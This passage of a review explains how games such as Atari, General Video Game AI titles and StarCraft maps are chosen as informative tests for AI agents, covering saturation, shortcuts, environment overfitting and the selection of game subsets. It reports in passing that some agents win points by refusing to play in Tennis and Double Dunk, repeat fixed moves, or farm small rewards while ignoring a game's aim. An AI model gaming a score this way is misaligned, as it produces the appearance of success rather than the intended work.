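# Which games make informative tests and training environments for AI agents

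## How games are used to train and test agents

Artificial intelligence researchers have used games since the field began, first as problems for programs to solve and later also as environments for them to learn in. Early chess and checkers programs worked from explicit rules and a compact description of the board. In the 2010s, researchers built systems that learned to play Atari video games from screen pixels, followed by systems that learned the board game Go and then the real-time strategy game StarCraft II. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers this history up to the present, when the player being tested is often a large language model that reads a description of the game and replies with a move.

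The choice of game limits what an experiment can show about an agent. Winning at chess is no evidence that an agent can bluff, since both players see the whole board, and winning at poker is no evidence that it can work with a partner.

### Players, policies and learning

A game has players and often an element of chance, such as a die or a shuffled deck, which game theorists treat as another player whose actions have fixed probabilities. At each moment the game is in some state, such as the position of the pieces. The player to move picks a legal action, which changes the state. A player's observation is whatever that player can see of the state. At the end, and in some games along the way, each player receives a payoff, which machine-learning researchers call a reward. A player's return is the sum of their rewards over one play of the game. *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues,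 2019) sets out these terms for a software library of games that researchers use for experiments. An agent's environment is the game or simulation in which it acts, including the rules, observations and rewards.

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same situation, while a stochastic policy chooses among actions with set probabilities, such as betting with a certain hand seven times in ten.

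Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial, error and reward. In one standard method, Q-learning, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return it can expect after taking action a in state s. After each move it compares that estimate with the reward r it has just received plus its estimate for the best action in the next state s′, which it discounts by a factor γ slightly below one. It then moves the old estimate part of the way towards the new figure, by a fraction α:

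Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

If the old estimate is 2, the reward is 1, the best next estimate is 5, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the new estimate is 2 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 × 5 − 2) = 2.35. Over very many moves, a reward that arrives only at the end of the game comes to affect the estimates for the early moves that led to it. In large games, a neural network replaces the table of estimates.

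In self-play, an agent trains against, or together with, copies of itself. The opponent is always about as strong as the learner, and nobody has to supply human games or a hand-written adversary. The drawback is that the opponent keeps changing. Lanctot and colleagues point out that an agent's return depends on every other player's policy as well as its own, so it cannot maximise that return in isolation. They regard this as the main challenge of multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), the training of several agents in a shared environment.

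### Kinds of games

Three payoff structures matter most. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other side's loss. In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same reward. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) considers the choice among payoff structures the most consequential line in an environment's specification.

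Games also differ in what the players can see. A game has perfect information if every player knows the full state, and imperfect information if something relevant is hidden, such as an opponent's cards. Simultaneous moves also count as hidden, because moving at the same time in rock-paper-scissors is equivalent to one player writing down a choice and placing it face down before the other chooses. The other two properties are whether the game involves chance and how many players it has.

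| Game | Payoffs | Information | Chance | Players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | zero-sum | perfect | none | two |
| Backgammon | zero-sum | perfect | dice | two |
| Two-player poker | zero-sum | imperfect | shuffled cards | two |
| Hanabi, a cooperative card game | common-payoff | imperfect | shuffled cards | two to five |
| Prisoner's dilemma | mixed-motive | imperfect (simultaneous moves) | none | two |
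| Werewolf, a game of hidden roles | zero-sum between two teams | imperfect | random roles | many |

Researchers choose games from this table based on the ability they want to train or test. In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026) matches chess to strategic planning, Werewolf to reasoning about what other players say, and poker to managing risk.

The payoffs determine what counts as good play. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins a point from the second if the sides match, and loses a point to the second if they differ. No pair of fixed choices is stable, because one player would always gain by turning their coin over. A set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The only one in matching pennies is for both players to choose heads or tails with equal probability, which gives each an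 expected score of zero.

A player who strays from the equilibrium strategy in matching pennies gives the opponent an opening. Suppose the first player shows heads 60 per cent of the time. An opponent who always shows tails then wins 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points a round on average. That figure is the first player's exploitability, the most an opponent could win on average against a strategy, beyond the value of the game (here zero). In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy has the best guaranteed result against any opponent, which is why so much research on such games aims for it. Training does not always reach an equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán warns that a learner limited to deterministic policies cannot represent the solution of matching pennies, and will circle through the four combinations of heads and tails as long as training lasts.

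Outside zero-sum games, there is much less reason to play an equilibrium strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players cooperates or defects. They receive 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 5 and the cooperator 0. Defecting scores more whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even though both players would prefer mutual cooperation. Common-payoff games may have several equally good equilibria, and players who choose different ones fail to coordinate, as when one driver keeps left and an oncoming driver keeps right. It is also hard to work out which player's action earned a shared reward, a problem that *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, lists as credit assignment.

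### Why researchers use games

Games are practical for training and testing agents because their rules and rewards are precise and easy to put into software, yet play can require long-range planning or guessing what another player thinks. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) gives this combination as part of their appeal. Games are also easy to repeat. In *A Continuous Information Gain Measure to Find the Most Discriminatory Problems*, Stephenson, Levine and colleagues (2018) recorded 3,990,760 plays of 108 small video games by 27 agents, an average of more than 1,300 plays for each pairing of agent and game. The scores are objective as well. *Game Arena* (2026) ranks language models by wins, losses, draws and chip counts, with no judge to interpret an answer. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* adds that a game against opponents becomes a harder test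 as the opponents improve.

People can also play the games used to test agents. For *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), 21 to 30 college students played each game without AI tools, through the same interface as the agents. The students with the highest scores received extra pay.

*AI GameStore* (2026) argues that people invent games to prepare for the challenges of the world, so an agent that excelled at all conceivable human games would show something like human general intelligence. That may be right, but nobody can test an agent on every conceivable game, and any actual collection is a sample that somebody chose. Stephenson and colleagues acknowledge that their own collection of about a hundred games might unintentionally favour one approach to AI.

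### When a game is informative

A game is informative if its results separate agents by the ability in question. Whether the results separate agents is easier to measure than whether that ability explains the separation. Repeating an experiment may well reverse the order of two agents that win 49 and 50 per cent of their games, but almost certainly not the order of two that win 10 and 90 per cent. Stephenson and colleagues measure separation as the average reduction in uncertainty about which agent is playing once its results are known. Identifying one of eight equally likely agents takes three bits of information. A game that four of them always win and the other four always lose supplies one bit.

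That number doesn't measure whether a game meets the second half of the definition, since agents can differ for reasons unrelated to the ability under test. There are four common ways for a game to fail one half or the other.

A game cannot rank agents if they all score near the maximum or all score zero. This would happen if ten agents each reached the exit of a one-turn maze in at least 99 of 100 attempts, or if all ten scored zero in a thousand-room maze because they were stopped after fifty steps. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the ceiling. If the models are bunched together at a lower level, they call it stagnated, because a better model may still pull ahead. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 text benchmarks for language models. They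 do not treat a human-level score as the mark of saturation, because models that have all reached human level can still differ measurably.

A shortcut is harder to spot because the agent still scores well. If a game of pairs meant to test memory lays out the cards in the same order every time, an agent can clear the table with one fixed sequence of moves and remember nothing about the cards it turned over. Researchers call this an open-loop policy because the agent's actions don't depend on what it observes. One way to check for shortcuts is to remove the intended difficulty and see whether the score jumps. *DiG-bench* (2026) is a set of 70 games whose rules the player has to discover. Google's Gemini beat 18 of them unaided and 69 once it had the rules, so finding the rules was most of the difficulty, at least for that model.

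A game may also provide the same information as another game. For example, a collection might include one game about crossing a road between cars and another about crossing a river on floating logs, and every agent might take the same rank in both. The second game then uses computing time without adding information. It can also skew an average over the collection by giving double weight to skill at timing a crossing.

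Finally, the score may depend on the opponents chosen. Suppose agent A wins 90 per cent of its games against each of eight weak opponents and 45 per cent against each of two strong ones, while agent B wins 55 per cent against all ten. A wins more games overall (81 per cent to 55), but B beats more opponents (ten to eight). Without the eight weak opponents, B leads on both counts. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), an experiment with a card game, found the same disagreement between measures. It used a Bradley–Terry rating, which gives each player a single strength number, fitted so that differences between ratings predict win probabilities. One agent led on this rating and another on matches won, though both measures worked as intended. Such a rating describes how an agent does against a particular set of opponents, but people tend to read it as describing the agent alone.

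### What "difficult" can mean

It is tempting to avoid these failures by picking hard games, but the word covers at least four different things.

One measure of a game's difficulty is the size of its game tree, which contains every possible course of play. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) gives the usual estimate for the board game Othello, which is 10^58 possible games, based on about 10 legal moves at each of 58 turns, and roughly 10^28 distinct positions. But a large tree doesn't by itself make a game hard. A game in which the player chooses among ten steps at each of a hundred turns, and wins by always stepping right, has 10^100 possible courses of play and is trivial.

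Games also differ in whether they have been solved. A game is ultra-weakly solved if we know the result of perfect play from the start but not how to achieve it. It is weakly solved if we also have a workable strategy that achieves it, and strongly solved if we know the result from every position that can arise. Takizawa weakly solved Othello by computation, showing that perfect play ends in a draw. Chess and Go remain unsolved, though programs have long beaten the best human players at both, so superhuman play need not be perfect. A solved game can still be a useful test, since the agent may not know the solution. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) found that small games with known perfect play can still distinguish between language models.

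How much effort a game takes depends heavily on who is playing. *DiG-bench* required only that at least one person beat each game on the first attempt, which happened for all 70. *Learn2Play Bench* used the best one, three and five players of each game as its human reference. "Human level" therefore means something very different in the two benchmarks.

For choosing a test, the most important meaning of difficulty is how much room current agents have left to improve, which can differ from all the other meanings. People could manage the games in *DiG-bench*, but Gemini failed at most of them. Specialist chess programs have played better than any person for many years, and in August 2025 Google still expected them to beat every leading language model "without a doubt". Chess therefore left plenty of room for improvement as a test of language models, but hardly any as a test of chess engines.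 In *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018) put this kind of difficulty on the same scale as agents' ability, so that an agent whose ability equals a game's difficulty succeeds half the time. The estimate comes from the agents' own results, so it can change when the set of agents changes. They argue that picking out the informative games also requires knowing how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. In a few games, the chance of success falls as ability rises.

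### Environment overfitting

A game can become less informative as researchers use it. Suppose a team tries two hundred settings of its learning method on one racing game, keeps the best and publishes the score. Even without any cheating, part of that score comes from the search through the settings, and on a different racing game the method may do no better than its rivals. This is called environment overfitting, which means tuning a method to one environment so that its score there overstates its performance elsewhere. In *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) suspect that this has happened with the StarCraft benchmark, which is heavily used in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning. They take the definition from a 2011 paper by Whiteson and colleagues, which compares the score with performance across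 a target distribution, the whole range of environments in which the method ought to work.

This habit is hard to break because the incentives encourage it. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes how researchers dismiss simpler environments as too easy, concentrate on the few that still look impressive, and then overfit to those for ever smaller gains. Atari was supposed to help by requiring a method to run on dozens of games with the same settings. But *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticizes a widespread return to tuning for each environment and picking convenient problems.

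Whiteson and colleagues proposed to sample one set of environments for tuning and a separate set for the test. Procedural generation makes this practical by using an algorithm to produce unlimited new game levels. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a platform game called CoinRun on this principle and found that agents overfitted to their training levels to a surprising extent. In that case the trained policy fits the levels too closely, which is a different fault from environment overfitting, where the researchers' method fits the game too closely. New levels expose the first fault much better than the second because they still belong to the same game, with the same controls and goal, so Luo and colleagues do not count success on them as evidence that a policy would transfer to another game.

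## Atari and other video-game collections: which games carry the information

A large set of different games may reveal that researchers have tuned a method to one game. The most widely used set comes from the Atari 2600, a home console released in 1977. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) linked an emulator of the console to a standard interface for learning agents. An agent sees the 160-by-210-pixel screen, chooses among 18 joystick actions and receives each change in score as its reward. Researchers usually report results on the same 57 games, including shooters, mazes, sports and platform games.

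### Why the collection is so varied

Bellemare and colleagues argued that a handful of problems could not test general competence, because a method can overfit to them and because such a test ignores the expert effort needed to adapt the method to anything new. For their own test, they wanted varied environments that resembled situations an agent might face in practice and were made by someone other than the experimenters.

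They also set aside five games (Asterix, Beam Rider, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders) for designing and tuning a method. Researchers were then to run the finished method on other games, ideally only once. For their own test, they drew 50 games at random from 123 suitable ones. One of their methods, DISCO, detected objects on the screen and learned from their positions and speeds. On Asterix, a tuning game, it scored 755, close to the 862 scored by a simpler method that recorded only which colours appeared where. On Zaxxon, which was not used for tuning, DISCO scored 70 and the simpler method scored 1,392.

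Later researchers often used the same games without separating those for tuning from those for testing. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), Machado, Bellemare and colleagues found that some studies chose their settings using the whole suite, and that others tuned for each game separately. Both practices make environment overfitting more likely.

Despite their variety, all the games shared a weakness. The console had no source of randomness, so the same joystick movements always produced the same result. A program called the Brute exploited this by searching for a high-scoring sequence of actions and repeating it. It beat the best learning method of its day on 45 of 55 games. Machado and colleagues countered it with "sticky actions", which give the game a fixed chance at every step (25 per cent in their tests) of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying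 out the new one. The Brute's score fell from 6,909 to 308 on Asterix and from 1,432 to 148 on Space Invaders. The deep Q-network (DQN), a version of Q-learning that had made Atari famous as a benchmark, went from 3,501 to 3,123 on Asterix and from 673 to 687 on Space Invaders.

### Turning 57 scores into one

Points in one Atari game mean nothing in another, so researchers convert them to a percentage scale on which random play is 0 and a human reference player is 100:

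normalised score = 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

In Breakout, random play averages 1.72 points and the human reference is 30.5, so an agent with 400 points has a human-normalised score of 1,384 per cent. In Montezuma's Revenge, random play averages 0 and the human reference is 4,753, so the same 400 points give a score of 8 per cent. The usual summary is the median over all games, because one extreme game can dominate the mean. In Bellemare and colleagues' first comparison, which used a different scale, one method had a far better average than the rest entirely because of its result in Zaxxon.

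A score of 100 per cent is also far below the best human play. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) put human world records on the same scale and found a median of about 4,400 per cent, compared with about 200 per cent for Rainbow, a strong successor to DQN.

Running all 57 games is expensive. Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022) estimated in *Atari-5* that one run of Rainbow on the full set takes 13,680 hours on a graphics processor and costs between $10,670 and $35,759 at cloud prices. They counted 17 algorithms with complete results on a public leaderboard, only one from outside Google and DeepMind. Researchers with less money test on a few games they choose themselves, which makes their results hard to compare.

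### Atari-5: five games that predict the rest

Aitchison and colleagues replaced personal choice with a statistical search. They collected published results for 116 algorithms and kept the 62 that had scores on at least 40 games. They then took the logarithm of each normalised score x, counting anything below random play as zero:

φ(x) = log₁₀(1 + x)

Without this step, games with very high scores would have outweighed the others. The Breakout score of 1,384 becomes 3.14, and the 8 per cent in Montezuma's Revenge becomes 0.97.

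For every possible set of five games, they fitted the linear combination of the five logarithms that best predicted the logarithm of the 57-game median. They left out Surround because too few algorithms had reported a score on it, which leaves about 3.8 million sets. To compare these, they repeatedly fitted the formula on nine-tenths of the algorithms and measured its error on the remaining tenth. The best set gave this formula:

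φ(median) ≈ 0.382 φ(Battle Zone) + 0.311 φ(Name This Game) + 0.124 φ(Phoenix) + 0.081 φ(Q*bert) + 0.068 φ(Double Dunk)

An agent that matches the human reference exactly in all five games has φ = 2.004 in each, and the formula predicts a median of about 85 per cent.

R² measures the fit as the share of the variation among algorithms that the formula accounts for. An R² of 1 would mean a perfect prediction.

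| Games used | R² | Approximate error in the median |
|---|---|---|
| Name This Game | 0.864 | 27.4% |
| Name This Game, Battle Zone, Phoenix | 0.976 | 13.7% |
| The five games of Atari-5 | 0.984 | 10.4% |
| Atari-5 plus Amidar, Bowling, Frostbite, Kung Fu Master and River Raid | 0.992 | 7.2% |
| The seven games of the early DQN paper | 0.756 | 38.9% |

One well-chosen game, Name This Game, therefore predicted the median better than the seven games on which DQN was first tested. In it, a diver guards treasure from a shark and an octopus. Zaxxon was a better single predictor, reaching 0.903 in a slightly more flexible regression, but it is not in the best set of five. Aitchison and colleagues wanted each smaller set to be part of the larger one, so that a team could start with one game and add others later.

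Even a rough predictor would get a high R² on these 62 algorithms, because their medians range from below 60 per cent to above 2,000. The 0.984 is therefore weaker evidence than it would be over a narrower range, and algorithms with similar scores are harder to order. Atari-5 wrongly put Rainbow ahead of another algorithm, IQN, estimating their medians at 225 and 215 when the true figures were 227 and 237. When Aitchison and colleagues applied the formula to four algorithms from a paper outside their data, the average error was 18.9 per cent and two of the four changed places. They suspect that the paper used different game settings. The search may also explain part of the gap, since the best of 3.8 million sets will partly by chance have fitted the 62 algorithms used to choose it. Several of those 62 are also versions of one another, so the held-out tenth resembles the rest more than it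 should.

### Ceilings, floors and duplicates

Scores on some games predicted almost nothing about an algorithm's median score. Surround had an R² of 0.002, and Pong and Tennis were also near the bottom. Aitchison and colleagues attribute this to low score caps that most algorithms easily reach. A game of Pong ends at 21 points, which is 118 per cent of the human reference, so algorithms with medians of 200 and 2,000 per cent can both score 118 per cent in Pong.

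In Tennis, an agent can also beat the human reference score by never serving. Random play loses nearly every point and averages −23.84, while the human reference is −8.3. An agent that never serves stays at 0, which gives it a human-normalised score of 153 per cent. Bellemare and colleagues had already noticed that refusing to play was the best of the policies they tried in Tennis.

A game stops separating agents once they all score near its maximum, and when that happens depends on the agents. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) compared two agents, each at two stages of training. In Boxing, where the maximum score is 100, all four results were between 97.9 and 99.9, while in Alien they ranged from 3,094 to 252,890. A higher maximum only delays the problem until agents improve. In Seaquest, the human reference score is about 42,000, but the four agents compared in *Agent57* (2020) all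 scored within two points of 999,999.

The "hard-exploration" games, such as Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Private Eye, are among the least informative. A player has to make a long series of correct moves before scoring, so an agent that learns from rewards has nothing to learn from until it happens to complete one. Many algorithms did no better than random play in these games, so their scores did little to predict how they did in other games. The cause seems to be the scarcity of rewards more than the difficulty of exploration. *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) uses ten games that are hard to explore but give frequent rewards, and these include Battle Zone and Q*bert, two of the Atari-5 games, and Zaxxon, the best single predictor.

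Five games can represent the whole collection partly because it contains near-duplicates. Alien and Ms. Pac-Man, the two most strongly correlated games, have very similar rules and differ mainly in their graphics. Aitchison and colleagues could account for 71.5 per cent of the variation in log scores across the whole collection using the Atari-5 scores alone, and 80 per cent using ten games.

Skiing was the main exception. Its scores fell as scores in Alien, Frostbite, Ms. Pac-Man and River Raid rose, with correlations of about −0.5. The player learns the score only at the end of the run, and an agent easily settles into racing downhill and ignoring the penalties for missed flags. Of the four agents in *Agent57* that had nearly reached the maximum score in Seaquest, two did worse than random play in Skiing. Choosing games by how well they predict the median will leave out a game like this,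 although it may be the one that shows what the leading methods can't do.

### Measuring how well a game separates agents

Stephenson and colleagues rated each game by how much information, in bits, its results give about which agent is playing, rather than trying to predict an overall score. Their games came from General Video Game AI, a collection of small games, many of them ports of familiar ones, built for a yearly competition in which entrants don't know the games in advance. Agents have 40 milliseconds for each move. In the version of the contest used in the study, they can also simulate a move's consequences before making it.

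For each agent a, the calculation starts from its mean result μₐ in a game and the standard deviation σₐ of its results. Suppose an observer sees a result equal to a's mean. How plausible is it that the player was really agent b? The measure treats results as normally distributed and gives b the weight

w(a, b) = exp[ −(μₐ − μ_b)² / 2(σₐ + σ_b)² ] / √( 2π(σₐ + σ_b)² )

Dividing by the total weight of all the agents, a included, turns this into a probability, p(b | a). With n agents, all equally likely at the start, the information gain of the game is

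I = log₂ n + (1/n) Σₐ Σ_b p(b | a) log₂ p(b | a)

The first term is the observer's uncertainty before seeing a result. The double sum is negative and subtracts the uncertainty that remains.

With two agents, a game can supply at most 1 bit. In this example, both have a standard deviation of 0.1, so σₐ + σ_b = 0.2. If their means are 0.1 and 0.9, the wrong agent gets exp(−8), or about 0.0003, times the weight of the right one. The observer is almost certain who played, and the gain is 0.996 bits. With means of 0.49 and 0.50, the wrong agent gets 0.999 times the weight of the right one, so the observer can do little better than guess, and the gain is less than a millionth of a bit.

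The same formula works for several games at once if you multiply the weights from each. Stephenson and colleagues used this to build a set, starting with the most informative game and then repeatedly choosing the game that added the most information to those already chosen. They counted both wins and points as results. For 27 agents, the maximum information is log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits.

| Game added | Bits from this game alone | Bits from the set so far |
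|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 1.89 | 1.89 |
| Invest | 1.62 | 3.08 |
| Labyrinthdual | 1.42 | 3.82 |
| Tercio | 1.45 | 4.23 |

Four of the 108 games supplied 89 per cent of the maximum information, and ten supplied almost 99 per cent. Intersection was the third most informative game on its own, at 1.59 bits, but it was not among the ten because it closely resembles Freeway and added little once Freeway was in the set.

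How informative a game is can depend on whether agents are compared by wins or by points. Every agent loses Invest, either by spending too much money or by running out of time, so wins and losses provide no information about how the agents differ. But the points they collect before losing vary so widely that Invest was the most informative game when only points were counted.

These figures also depend on which agents were tested. In the Atari game Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the two learning methods that Machado and colleagues tested without sticky actions scored almost the same, 32.1 and 32.2.

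Stephenson and colleagues report that in some games in their collection, the agents' results went strongly against the pattern in most of the others. By picking the right games, they could make nearly any of the algorithms come first. Whoever chooses the games for a contest between such agents can therefore strongly influence which one wins, intentionally or not.

### Does predicting the suite make a good test?

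Atari-5 estimates the 57-game median with less computation, so it can hardly be a better test of general ability than the median itself. The median is the 29th highest of 57 scores, so an agent could raise its 20 worst scores from zero to just below that level without changing it. If an algorithm designed for hard-exploration games made such gains, the median would not show them. Aitchison and colleagues found that Atari-5 predicts scores on those games poorly, and they advise researchers who care about them to report them separately. They also prove that no score based on only part of a collection can always rank the better agent higher, because two agents may differ only in a game that was left out.

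A game can also predict well without measuring much skill. In Double Dunk, a basketball game, random play averages −18.55 and the human reference score is −16.4. An agent that avoids playing finishes at 0, which counts as 863 per cent of human performance. Double Dunk still improved the prediction, because a game's scores only need to rise and fall with the median to help predict it.

The weights are based on past algorithms, whose designers had no special reason to care about Battle Zone. Battle Zone now has the largest weight in a published formula, which gives teams a reason to tune for it, and gains made that way may not extend to the other 52 games. Aitchison and colleagues provide a separate set of games for tuning (Assault, Ms. Pac-Man and Yars' Revenge). This revives the split between tuning and test games that Bellemare and colleagues proposed, and it will work only if researchers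 follow it more closely than they did before.

The information-gain measure also depends on past agents. A game that defeats every current agent provides no information, but it may become the most informative game once one agent learns to play it. Stephenson and colleagues accept that there is no "true" set of most discriminating games, and they recommend using their selection for early experiments and testing more fully afterwards. If the full collection favours one approach to AI, the few games that best summarise the collection will probably favour it too.

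### The case for games that researchers did not make

By 2025 many researchers regarded Atari as finished. Some agents had reached superhuman scores, by the usual measure, after less than two hours of play. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, accepts that the collection may no longer be useful if the goal is only to play Atari well. But Castro thinks the goal should be to understand why learning methods work, so that researchers can apply them to other problems. Atari helps with that because reviewers know the games thoroughly, the games vary in difficulty and in how often they give rewards, and researchers can extend them, for instance by hiding part of the screen or adding a second player.

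Castro also favors these games because professional designers wrote them for people to enjoy, with no learning algorithm in mind. A researcher who builds an environment to test a method may unintentionally build in the assumptions the method relies on. Castro sees this experimenter bias in many recent environments made specifically for reinforcement learning.

Pong shows what a game designed outside AI research can add. Bellemare and colleagues compared the Atari game with versions that researchers had written for their own experiments, in which objects obey simple laws of motion. In the Atari version, the paddle responds so irregularly that predicting its position requires knowing the last 18 actions. Researchers probably wouldn't add such a quirk on purpose, but real problems are full of them.

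This is a good argument for the games as written, but researchers decide many of the observations and rewards that are also part of an agent's environment. Castro documents how much these choices matter. Researchers often repeat each action for four frames, which changes what an agent can react to, and cut every reward to between −1 and 1, which makes a gain of 1 point look the same as a gain of 1,000. By default, two popular software libraries end an episode when the player loses a life, while two others continue until the game is over, and this choice can change results substantially.

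Independent design doesn't guarantee a sound reward, either. Machado and colleagues note that in some games an agent can maximise its score by repeatedly collecting a series of small rewards and ignoring what a person would consider the aim. The designers didn't need the score to prevent this, because they could rely on human players wanting to see the next level.

The choice of games can also reintroduce bias. Castro compared DQN with Rainbow on different subsets of Atari and found that their ranking could change dramatically with the subset. Castro advises tuning on one set of games, comparing on another, and studying the results game by game instead of relying on a total. Per-game results at least let a reader see whether an advantage comes from one unusual game.

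Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) also defend Atari in *JAXtari*, arguing that high scores have hidden how little the agents understand. They rewrote more than 45 of the games to make them easy to alter, trained agents on the normal versions of 15, and then tested those agents on altered versions without further training. Some alterations changed only colours or the look of objects, and some made the game easier. The agents usually did worse, even on the easier versions. A person who has learned Kangaroo, in which monkeys harass the player, would be unlikely to do worse with the monkeys gone. These tests make a saturated game informative again, but they somewhat weaken the argument that Atari is independent of AI researchers, since researchers wrote the alterations and picked the 15 games.

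### How researchers choose games now

Researchers still use personal judgement as well as statistics to choose games. *Endpoint Replay* (2026) uses the Atari-5 games but adds seven others for the variety of their problems, including Pong as a test of sparse, delayed rewards. *MHWA* (2026) trains on 14 games and runs its smaller experiments on six, taken from earlier work for their mix of difficulty levels and numbers of available actions. A hand-picked set is fine for a narrow question, as in *Emergence of Exploration*, which studies exploration and uses games that demand it. It is a problem when a paper presents the average over such a set as a measure of general ability.

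Other researchers have questioned whether the set of games should be fixed. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) studies methods that use the results so far to choose what to evaluate next. It tests them on published scores of eight agents, one of them a human expert, in 57 Atari games. Two simple methods, including plain averaging, did worst on these scores, although they had done well on artificial data. *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* (2025) looks for the best agent in each game instead of ranking agents overall, which avoids having to decide which games are representative.

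*AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) has the most careful recent selection of games. It tests vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, on 20 Atari games that depend on seeing motion and that a person could understand from a 30-second clip and the rules. It also avoids games that are too similar, so it includes Pac-Man but not Ms. Pac-Man. The game pauses while the model chooses its next action, so slow models are not penalised.

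Fu and colleagues then used three statistical tests, with ten runs per model, to check whether each game separated the models. They tested whether the best model clearly beat random play, whether the top quarter of models clearly beat the bottom quarter, and whether differences between models explained enough of the overall variation in scores. Eighteen of the 20 games passed at least two tests, and the other two passed one. The 20 include Boxing and Tennis, although specialised agents had long since reached the maximum score in both. Language models still have room to improve. Fu and colleagues could obtain trained specialists for 16 of the games, and the specialist ranked first in 14 of those, ahead of models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

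These tests show that the games separate the models, but not whether differences in perceiving motion are the reason. To find out, Fu and colleagues showed the models short sequences of frames from ten of the games and asked multiple-choice questions about them. Accuracy ranged from 61 to 100 per cent on questions about what was visible in a single frame, and from 47 to 74 per cent on questions about which way something was moving. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered every single-frame question correctly but misjudged the movement in about a third of cases, so a failure to see what is on the screen doesn't explain its trouble with the games.

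## StarCraft battles: a cooperative benchmark that could be played without looking

The Brute, a program that repeated fixed joystick movements, beat learning methods at Atari games without looking at the screen. Researchers later found a similar weakness in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), the most popular test of whether agents can cooperate when each sees only part of what is happening. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced the test because most papers on cooperative agents used small problems their authors had invented, which made progress hard to measure.

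### One agent for each unit

StarCraft II is a war game in which a player normally runs an economy and commands a whole army, as DeepMind's program AlphaStar did. SMAC keeps only the fighting. On each of its maps, two small armies fight. A separate learning agent controls each unit in one army, and the game's built-in AI controls the other army with hand-written rules. The learning team wins if it kills every enemy before time runs out.

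A unit can see to a distance of 9 and shoot to a distance of 6. It observes the position, health and type of every unit in sight, but its observations don't distinguish a teammate out of sight from a dead one. At each step it can move in one of four directions, stop, or attack an enemy within range. All the agents receive the same reward, which depends on the damage they do, the enemies they kill and whether they win. Researchers model this kind of task as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), in which each agent sees only part of the state and acts on its own observations.

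Samvelyan and colleagues designed the maps to require techniques that skilled StarCraft players practise. The most basic is focus fire, in which the whole team attacks one enemy at a time. Suppose two units face two enemies with 10 health each, and everyone does 1 point of damage per turn. If each unit attacks a different enemy, both enemies survive until turn 10 and do a total of 20 points of damage. If both units attack the same enemy, it dies on turn 5 and the other on turn 10, so the team takes only 15.

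Some maps require a specific tactic. On one, three Stalkers, which shoot, face five Zealots, which fight hand to hand. The Stalkers can win only by kiting, which means retreating so that the Zealots give chase and killing them one after another. On the corridor map, six Zealots have to block a narrow passage so that 24 Zerglings can't surround them.

During training, the learning algorithm may use the position and health of every unit on the map, but during testing each agent can use only its own observations and past actions. This arrangement, called centralised training with decentralised execution, suits agents that can learn in a simulator but will have to work with limited communication.

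QMIX, the best method in the original tests, gives each agent i its own estimate Qᵢ of the value of each action, based on that agent's history. During training, another network combines these estimates into a value for the whole team, Q_tot, using weights that depend on the full state. The weights are always positive, so raising any Qᵢ raises Q_tot. If Q_tot = 2Q₁ + 3Q₂, for example, the team's value is highest when each agent picks the action with its own highest estimate. The agents can do that without the full state or the other network.

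QMIX won over 95 per cent of its battles on the five easiest of the 14 maps in the original paper. On the five hardest, only QMIX made real progress, and only on two. A simple script that made the whole team attack the nearest enemy did rather badly, which Samvelyan and colleagues took as a sign that the maps required more complex behaviour. That was a fair inference, but a complex series of moves can be hard to find and still need no adjustment once found.

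### Few environments and hand-picked maps

Gorsane and colleagues examined 75 published papers on cooperative MARL from 2016 to 2022. SMAC appeared in 37 of them, and the multi-agent particle environment, a set of simple tasks in which dots move around a plane, appeared in 33. The papers used 29 environments in total, but the most common number per paper was one.

Researchers often considered SMAC enough on its own because it has many maps. The software includes 23, 14 of which were in the original paper. But most papers reported results on only a few, and there was no agreed list, so authors could choose maps after seeing their results.

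To find out how much the choice of maps could matter, Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed the original SMAC data. Over all 14 maps, QMIX beat VDN, a simpler method that adds up the agents' values. They then picked two easy, two medium and two hard maps, a typical selection for a paper. On those six maps, the two methods performed equally well and VDN learned faster.

The maps were also close to saturation. Gorsane and colleagues traced the best published win rate in each year for 14 of the most popular maps, which may not be the same 14 as in the original paper. By 2021 most of these rates were at or near 100 per cent, and a few were around 80 to 90. Results for the same method also varied widely between papers. The figures for QMIX differed even when papers used the same map, game version and training time.

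Gorsane and colleagues proposed a standard protocol:

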